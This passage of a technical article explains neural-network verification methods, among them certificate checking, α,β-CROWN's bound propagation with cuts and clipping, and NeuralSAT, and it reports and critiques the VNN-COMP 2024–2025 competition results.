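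The checker accepted every case for 97 of the 113 queries. Across all queries, it rejected only 77 of more than 1.46 million cases, probably because of rounding errors in the multipliers. Isac and colleagues passed those 77 to cvc5, a more precise SMT solver, which confirmed within 20 seconds each that Marabou's answers were right, even though the checker had rejected its proofs. SMT solvers are far too slow for whole networks, but branching had already reduced each case to a much easier problem.

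This checker is simpler than Marabou, but Isac and colleagues asked users to trust it without a formal proof. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) addresses this with a checker developed in the theorem prover Imandra and a formal proof of the part of Farkas' lemma that the checker needs. In 2025, Yang and colleagues wrote that there was still no fully verified checker for verifiers of conventional networks.

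*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) aims to make this kind of proof smaller, and *PICID* (2025) uses it to speed up the search through clause learning. In the example above, the contradiction in the second case doesn't depend on the first neuron, so the verifier can record that the second neuron must be active and skip the inactive case in every other branch.

### Certificates made of fractions

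If the checker uses floating point, it may also make rounding errors. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proposes a verifier whose certificates contain only fractions, which a checker can add and multiply exactly. The companion paper, *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025), stresses that the solver producing the certificate can still use floating point. If the solver's multipliers are wrong, the exact check fails.

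Gokavarapu works through a network with z₁ = max(0, 2x − 1), z₂ = max(0, ½ − x) and output y = z₁ − z₂, where x lies between 0 and 1. The task is to show that y can't reach 1.1. Four inequalities are enough:

- z₁ ≤ 1
- −z₂ ≤ 0
- y − z₁ + z₂ ≤ 0
- −y ≤ −1.1

Adding them gives 0 ≤ −0.1, which is impossible, so the certificate consists of four multipliers that are all 1.

The proposed verifier starts with the linear relaxation. If this doesn't settle the question, the verifier looks for ReLUs whose values in the relaxed solution are inconsistent, encodes some of them exactly and tries again. If a model with only some of its ReLUs encoded exactly has no solution, the fully exact model has none either, so the verifier can often avoid encoding the rest exactly. It splits the problem only when this process fails.

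The verifier can also combine bounds from separate branches. In the example, y is at most 0 when x ≤ ½ and at most 1 when x ≥ ½, so it is at most 1 overall. Gokavarapu suggests reusing such combined bounds throughout the search. This is valid only if the branches together cover the whole input set, because a bound from one part of the set may be false elsewhere.

Gokavarapu reports no experiments and released no software, so the method's speed and certificate sizes on real networks are unknown. The paper contains proofs, pseudocode, this small example and a plan for testing on standard benchmarks.

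## Branch and bound on GPUs, and the verification competition

Bunel and colleagues argued in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that Reluplex, Planet and the integer-programming verifiers are all forms of branch and bound. When an integer-programming solver splits on a ReLU's binary variable, it is doing the same thing as an SMT solver that chooses between the active and inactive case. The methods differ mainly in how they bound a case, what they split on and which case they examine next.

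These parts are interchangeable. Bunel and colleagues combined parts of existing verifiers and achieved a speedup of two orders of magnitude over earlier methods. Later researchers replaced the slowest part, the linear program solved for every case. The strongest verifiers now bound cases with matrix arithmetic on a GPU. One of them, α,β-CROWN, won the field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, in 2024 and 2025.

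### Bounds without a linear program

Like DeepPoly, α,β-CROWN bounds each ReLU with straight lines and substitutes them backwards from the output to the input pixels. DeepPoly fixes its lines in advance, whereas α,β-CROWN adjusts them to get the best bound.

The small network from the start shows how. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, its neurons are h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, x − 0.5), and its output is y = h₁ − h₂. The task is to prove that y never exceeds 0.6. An upper bound on y needs a line above h₁ and a line below h₂. The upper edge of the triangle gives h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2. For h₂, every line α(x − 0.5) with α between 0 and 1 lies below the ReLU. Substituting both gives

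y ≤ 0.5 + 0.5α + (0.5 − α)x

With α = 0, the right-hand side can reach 1, and with α = 1 it can reach 1.5. With α = 0.5, x cancels and the bound is 0.75, the same as the linear program gave. α,β-CROWN searches for good values of α with gradient steps. Every value between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time.

### Enforcing a split with a multiplier

A bound of 0.75 is still above 0.6, so the verifier has to split. Suppose it splits on the second neuron. In the inactive case, x ≤ 0.5 and h₂ = 0, so y ≤ (x + 1)/2. But backward substitution maximizes this expression over the whole input range, including x above 0.5, so it gives a bound of 1, which is worse than before.

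The remedy is to add a term β(0.5 − x), where β is any non-negative number. The term is never negative when x ≤ 0.5, so the bound stays valid in this case, and it penalises values of x that violate the condition. The bound becomes

y ≤ 0.5 + 0.5β + (0.5 − β)x

which is lowest at β = 0.5, where it equals 0.75. The active case works the same way with the term β(x − 0.5), and its best bound is also 0.75. Each split neuron gets its own multiplier β, and the verifier optimises the β's together with the α's.

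Neither case is settled, so the verifier also splits on the first neuron. When the first neuron is active and the second inactive, y equals x, and β = 1 gives a bound of 0.5. The bounds in the other three cases are also below 0.6, which completes the proof with four cases. Two cases would have been enough if the verifier had split on the first neuron first, so a good rule for choosing the next neuron can save a lot of work.

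Substitution is faster than solving a linear program over the same constraints, though the linear program would give a bound at least as tight for each case. Bounding a case by substitution takes a few matrix products, and all the cases share the network's weights and differ only in which neurons are fixed, so a GPU can bound thousands of them at once. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reports that one version of the verifier went through 92 million cases in 99 seconds on a set of small control problems.

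On those problems, the verifier split the input range instead of the neurons. This works well for networks with few inputs, such as the collision-avoidance networks. An image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, and halving one pixel's range barely changes the bound, so verifiers usually split neurons for image networks.

Bound propagation also applies to functions that a linear program cannot encode exactly. α,β-CROWN handles sigmoids, trigonometric functions and Transformers, and can split a neuron's range at a point other than zero.

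### What integer programming still contributes

α,β-CROWN still uses integer programming in two ways. According to its developers, whose account appears in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, it passes some smaller networks to a solver with an encoding taken from Tjeng and colleagues. It computes the neuron bounds itself first, by backward substitution with optimised α's, so the solver gets tight constants without the thousands of linear programs that MIPVerify needed.

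The other use is cutting planes. An integer-programming solver derives cuts, and some of them link several neurons, which no single-neuron relaxation can do. GCP-CROWN, a component of α,β-CROWN, includes such cuts when it computes the bound. Like a split condition, a cut is a linear inequality, so it can get a multiplier in the same way.

The drawback is that the solver must be able to handle the network at all. BICCOS, a newer component, avoids this by inferring cuts from the cases that the search has already settled. Let z be 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. Suppose the verifier has proved that no adversarial example exists when neurons 3 and 12 are active and neuron 8 is inactive. Any remaining adversarial example must then satisfy

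z₃ + (1 − z₈) + z₁₂ ≤ 2

If the proof also works without the condition on neuron 12, the cut becomes z₃ + (1 − z₈) ≤ 1, which is stronger and applies in many more branches. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) includes the developers' explanation that they meant BICCOS to bring cuts to large networks without an external solver.

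Zhou and colleagues compared these versions. The table shows verified accuracy, with the mean time per verified image in brackets. The last column is an upper limit on the verified accuracy any verifier could reach.

| Network | β-CROWN, no cuts | With solver's cuts | With BICCOS | Clip-and-Verify with BICCOS | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv, ε = 0.3 | 71.0% (4.3 s) | 71.5% (6.6 s) | 76.0% (6.9 s) | 76.0% (6.4 s) | 76.5% |
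| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix, ε = 2/255 | 42.0% (4.0 s) | 47.5% (10.5 s) | 48.0% (9.0 s) | 48.0% (7.5 s) | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv, ε = 2/255 | 47.0% (8.3 s) | 49.5% (12.2 s) | 51.0% (10.8 s) | 51.5% (7.7 s) | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-100, residual | 59.5% (8.2 s) | – | 60.5% (8.8 s) | 65.5% (8.2 s) | 84.0% |
| TinyImageNet, residual | 67.5% (8.7 s) | – | 69.0% (9.7 s) | 72.0% (10.5 s) | 78.5% |

On every network where Zhou and colleagues report both, BICCOS proved at least as many images robust as the solver's cuts did. They report no results with the solver's cuts on the two largest benchmarks. Both kinds of cut helped most on the smaller networks. On CIFAR-100, BICCOS added only one percentage point, and most of the gain came from clipping.

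### Clip-and-Verify

The four-case proof above was longer than necessary because the verifier kept using an outdated bound. The line h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 is the best one if x can be as large as 1. But once the verifier has assumed x ≤ 0.5, the first neuron's sum cannot exceed 0.5, and the line can be lowered to (x + 1)/3. Its maximum is 0.5, which settles the inactive case. In the active case, x lies between 0.5 and 1, so the first neuron is always active and y is exactly 0.5, which means one split is enough for the proof.

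Verifiers did not recompute the bounds on all inner neurons after every split because, in a large network, this would take far longer than bounding the output. Existing implementations computed the inner bounds once at the start and kept them. Zhou and colleagues found two ways to update them with less computation.

Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box. Suppose two inputs each lie between −1 and 1, and a split implies x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1. Since x₂ is at least −1, x₁ can be at most 0, and the same holds for x₂. The box shrinks to a quarter of its size, and the verifier then evaluates its stored linear bounds for every neuron on the smaller box. In one network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, this took 0.3 seconds per case, while fully recomputing the bounds took 10 seconds.

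Complete clipping uses the condition itself instead of a box around it. For a neuron with the sum x₁ + x₂ + 0.5, the condition x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1 keeps the sum at or below −0.5, so the neuron is always inactive. The shrunken box alone allows a sum as large as 0.5, which would make the neuron seem unstable.

To get such a bound, the verifier attaches a multiplier to the condition and searches for the multiplier's best value. The bound is a piecewise linear function of the multiplier, and its slope changes only where an input's coefficient becomes zero, as happened at β = 0.5 in the one-input example. The verifier sorts these points and picks the best, which takes about n log n steps for n inputs and gives the exact optimum for one condition. With several conditions, it optimises one multiplier at a time, which is approximate but still gives a valid bound.

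Zhou and colleagues compared the GPU procedure with Gurobi, limited to ten simplex iterations per linear program. Gurobi took 2.47 seconds per round and the GPU procedure took 0.0028 seconds, about 880 times less. The mean errors were similar, at 0.0007 and 0.00085.

Both kinds of clipping can also show that the conditions of a case contradict each other, so the verifier needs no further work on that case. When the verifier splits the input range, the linear bound on the output may prove part of a box safe even if it can't prove the whole box safe. Clipping can then remove that part before the verifier splits the rest.

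The next table gives the number of cases and the total time for three such benchmarks. The relaxed version clips each half of a box after splitting it, which worked better than clipping the whole box beforehand.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of neural controllers | 142 million, 115 s | 66 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 7.2 million, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
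| Database and video systems (NN4Sys) | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping always left the fewest cases, but it was the slowest method on NN4Sys because each case took much longer. The times without clipping seem to come from the 2024 competition, so comparing the numbers of cases is safer. Clipping raised the number of properties the verifier could prove from 138 to 139 on ACAS Xu and did not change it on the other two benchmarks.

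Clipping made a greater difference on harder problems. For a controller that keeps a simulated quadrotor stable, α,β-CROWN without clipping had no answer after three days. With relaxed clipping it took 58 hours, and with complete clipping 22 hours. For a version with a larger range of starting states, it finished only with complete clipping, after 29 hours and about 1.5 billion cases.

Clipping every neuron in a large image network would take too long, so the verifier clips only those whose bounds seem to matter most. On CIFAR-100, clipping without cuts raised verified accuracy from 59.5% to 63.0%.

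### Clause learning for ReLU networks

NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, does the same search in the style of an SMT solver. A SAT-style search chooses which ReLUs are active, and a second component computes bounds on the network, much as α,β-CROWN does. When these bounds rule out an adversarial example for those choices, NeuralSAT learns a clause.

In the BICCOS example, the clause would be "neuron 3 is inactive, or neuron 8 is active", which expresses the same fact as the cut z₃ + (1 − z₈) ≤ 1. The SAT search uses the clause for propagation, setting neuron 8 to active as soon as it sets neuron 3 to active. A bounding method uses the cut to tighten its relaxation, which can help even before the search has fixed either neuron.

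NeuralSAT runs on a GPU. It uses Gurobi to solve linear programs and doesn't need Gurobi's integer programming. Its developers stress that it needs no tuning for individual benchmarks. It came last of eight verifiers in the 2024 competition and second of seven in 2025.

Marabou, Reluplex's successor, splits ReLUs into cases and divides the cases among parallel processors. It combines this search with bounds from abstract interpretation and a specialised convex optimisation procedure. It runs on CPUs and came third in the 2024 competition. In the competition results that Zhou and colleagues collected, Marabou proved 134 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties. It also proved the property in 19 of 30 problems on small CIFAR-10 networks, but in none on the large CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks.

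Marabou's 2024 entry also shows the risk of relying on a numerical solver. For Vision Transformers, Marabou computed bounds and then passed the problem to Gurobi. The problem is nonlinear because these networks multiply variables together and contain a softmax. Brix and colleagues report that Gurobi could return "infeasible" for such problems even though counterexamples were expected, and Marabou then reported false proofs. The α,β-CROWN team helped find the error.

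### The 2025 competition

VNN-COMP began in 2020 as a friendly comparison without a ranking. It now runs all entrants automatically on rented cloud machines of equal cost. In 2025, each team could choose 64 processor cores without a GPU, 32 cores with an A10G GPU, or 8 cores with an older V100 GPU. Teams had to lock their settings before the organisers published the final test problems.

A verifier earns 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing for an undecided problem, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. Speed doesn't matter within the time limit. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which may total at most six hours. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best verifier on each benchmark gets 100, which gives a benchmark of 12 problems the same weight as one of 1,080.

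Eight teams submitted verifiers in 2025, and one withdrew during the evaluation. The regular track had the 16 benchmarks that at least half of the teams voted for. Nine others formed an extended track.

The table shows the regular track. Kaulen and colleagues published two rankings, and these figures come from the one in which a counterexample is valid if it violates the property to within 0.000001.

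| Verifier | Main method | External solver | Hardware | Score | Problems settled | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Bound propagation, branch and bound | Gurobi, on some benchmarks | GPU | 1,600 | 2,575 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | Clause learning with bounds | Gurobi, for linear programs | GPU | 1,360 | 2,425 | 17 |
| PyRAT | Abstract interpretation, branch and bound | None | CPU | 1,219 | 2,090 | 2 |
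| CORA | Propagating sets of values, splitting | None | GPU | 955 | 1,854 | 20 |
| nnenum | Propagating sets of values, splitting | GLPK or Gurobi, for linear programs | CPU | 741 | 1,596 | 0 |
| NNV | Propagating sets of values | None | GPU | 697 | 1,082 | 19 |
| SobolBox | Sampling | Z3, to read and check properties | CPU | 529 | 1,057 | 437 |

α,β-CROWN got the highest possible score, which means that no verifier beat it on any regular benchmark. It settled 2,575 of 2,699 problems. That share, 95%, makes the task look easier than it is, because 1,080 of the problems concerned text classifiers with only 128 hidden neurons. Of the 124 problems it left open, 71 were on CIFAR-100, 25 on TinyImageNet and 27 on networks with seven layers of 250 neurons. The last was in an indoor-vision benchmark, where PyRAT found a proof.

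The winning team also proposed four of the 16 regular benchmarks, including CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and these four account for most of its lead. On the other twelve, NeuralSAT scored 1,179 out of 1,200. The team removed every problem that a basic version of CROWN could verify from the two image benchmarks. This makes them a good test of advanced methods but a poor guide to how often verification succeeds on ordinary images.

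Developers of four of the other entrants helped write the competition's report. None of those entrants won, and the evaluation was automatic, so their involvement is less of a concern than the choice of benchmarks.

Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, announced the next competition for 24 and 25 July 2026 in Lisbon, with broadly the same procedures.

### Wrong answers

The two rankings exist because of rounding. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on the machine where the verifier had run but not on the one where the organisers checked them. Under the strict rule, such a counterexample doesn't count. Allowing a small tolerance fixes this, but the organisers may then also accept an input that doesn't quite violate the property, and penalise a verifier for a correct proof. This may have happened to PyRAT, whose two wrong answers appear only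 under the tolerant rule.

Most of the other differences are clearly errors. The SoundnessBench benchmark has 50 problems with counterexamples that its designers hid from gradient attacks. α,β-CROWN, whose team had designed the benchmark, found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT found 30 and reported proofs for 12 other problems, and CORA reported 18 proofs. All of these proofs must be false, yet the strict rule gave them full points, probably because the counterexamples failed to replay exactly.

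The strict rule also put NNV first on CIFAR-100, where it reported proofs for 190 of the 200 problems. Under the tolerant rule, 19 of those proofs counted as wrong and NNV's score fell to zero. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, and NNV may have used it here. SobolBox, which samples inputs and cannot prove anything, reported that 816 of the 1,080 text-classifier problems were safe. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 647 of the same problems, and 403 of SobolBox's results counted as wrong under the tolerant rule.

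A false proof goes undetected under either rule if no entrant finds a counterexample. α,β-CROWN therefore hasn't been shown to be free of errors, and it can run in 32-bit arithmetic, where rounding is coarser. Kaulen and colleagues write that a long-term goal for the competition is to have proofs that a separate program could check.

### The largest and hardest networks

The next table shows how the size of a network relates to its difficulty. "Settled" again includes both proofs and counterexamples.

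| Benchmark | Parameters | Time limit | Problems | Settled by α,β-CROWN | Settled by the next best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 | 186 | 186 (NeuralSAT, nnenum) |
| Boolean formulas as ReLU networks | 100–35,000 | – | 100 | 100 | 100 (NeuralSAT, CORA) |
| ReLUSplitter | 13,000–625,000 | – | 220 | 171 | 77 (PyRAT) |
| Vision Transformers, CIFAR-10, ε = 1/255 | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 200 | 125 | 83 (PyRAT) |
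| CIFAR-100, residual | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 200 | 129 | 112 (NeuralSAT) |
| TinyImageNet, residual | 3.6 million | 100 s | 200 | 175 | 153 (NeuralSAT) |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | – | 18 | 18 | 15 (nnenum) |

α,β-CROWN settled every problem in only one of the four image benchmarks in the table, the one with the largest network, VGG-16. Its 18 problems range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values, and changing only a few pixels leaves most neurons stable. nnenum settled 15 of them without a GPU. The Vision Transformers have about a two-thousandth as many parameters as VGG-16, but 75 of their 200 problems remained open. The benchmark's designers had already removed problems that were easy to prove or refute.

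ReLUSplitter tests the effect of unstable neurons directly. It rewrites an existing network to compute the same function with more unstable neurons. α,β-CROWN failed on 22% of the resulting verification problems, which include rewritten ACAS Xu networks and small image classifiers.

The ACAS Xu results show that verifiers have become much faster on small networks. Reluplex took from seconds to days to check the original properties, and some checks never finished. In 2025, three verifiers solved each of the 186 problems within 116 seconds, and one of them, nnenum, used only CPUs.

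The Boolean formula benchmark uses the construction from the NP-completeness proof to test verifiers on problems with known answers. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 100 random formulas with 2 to 100 variables and wrote each as a ReLU network. Three verifiers got all 100 right, while PyRAT settled only 59, including 9 of the 50 formulas that have no solution. A SAT solver would be the natural choice for the original formulas, so this benchmark is more a check on correctness than a practical use of verifiers.

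### Binarized traffic-sign networks

The extended track included three binarized classifiers for German traffic signs, with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters and input images of 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 pixels. Their test accuracy ranged from 81.5% to 96.5%. The benchmark used three images per network at each of five radii (1, 3, 5, 10 and 15), making 45 problems with a limit of 480 seconds each.

Only α,β-CROWN scored any points. It found 43 counterexamples, proved nothing and left two problems open. So the networks were not robust on at least 96% of the problems, even though the smallest radius is tiny if its unit is one grey level out of 255. The designers had chosen these architectures for accuracy, whereas Jia and Rinard trained their networks to be robust and easy to verify.

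This benchmark would have suited a SAT solver with built-in cardinality constraints, particularly the third network, which has no real-valued parameters. But no such solver was among the ranked entrants, so the competition doesn't show how MiniSatCS or the solver by Yang and colleagues would compare with α,β-CROWN on these networks. The benchmark also had too few robust images to test these solvers' main strength, proving that no adversarial example exists.

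### Does plain integer programming still win anywhere?

SAIL (2020), a research group at Imperial College London, entered a plain integer-programming verifier called VENUS in the first competition and reported that it was among the top performers on several benchmarks. Five years later, none of the seven ranked verifiers relied mainly on integer programming. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best ones have converged on bound propagation with branch and bound on GPUs.

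The closest thing to a direct comparison is a benchmark of 30 problems on small CIFAR-10 networks. Venus2, a later version of Venus, proved 17 in an earlier competition. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, β-CROWN proved 20 without cuts, 25 with cuts from an integer-programming solver, and 27 with BICCOS and complete clipping. At most 29 were provable. The hardware differed, so the gap between 17 and 20 means little, but the gap between 17 and 27 is harder to attribute to hardware.

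The evidence is more favourable to integer programming on smaller networks. The α,β-CROWN team uses a solver for some of them even though it has fast bound propagation. That suggests a solver can be the better choice once it has tight bounds, although the competition results don't show which problems the solver settled.
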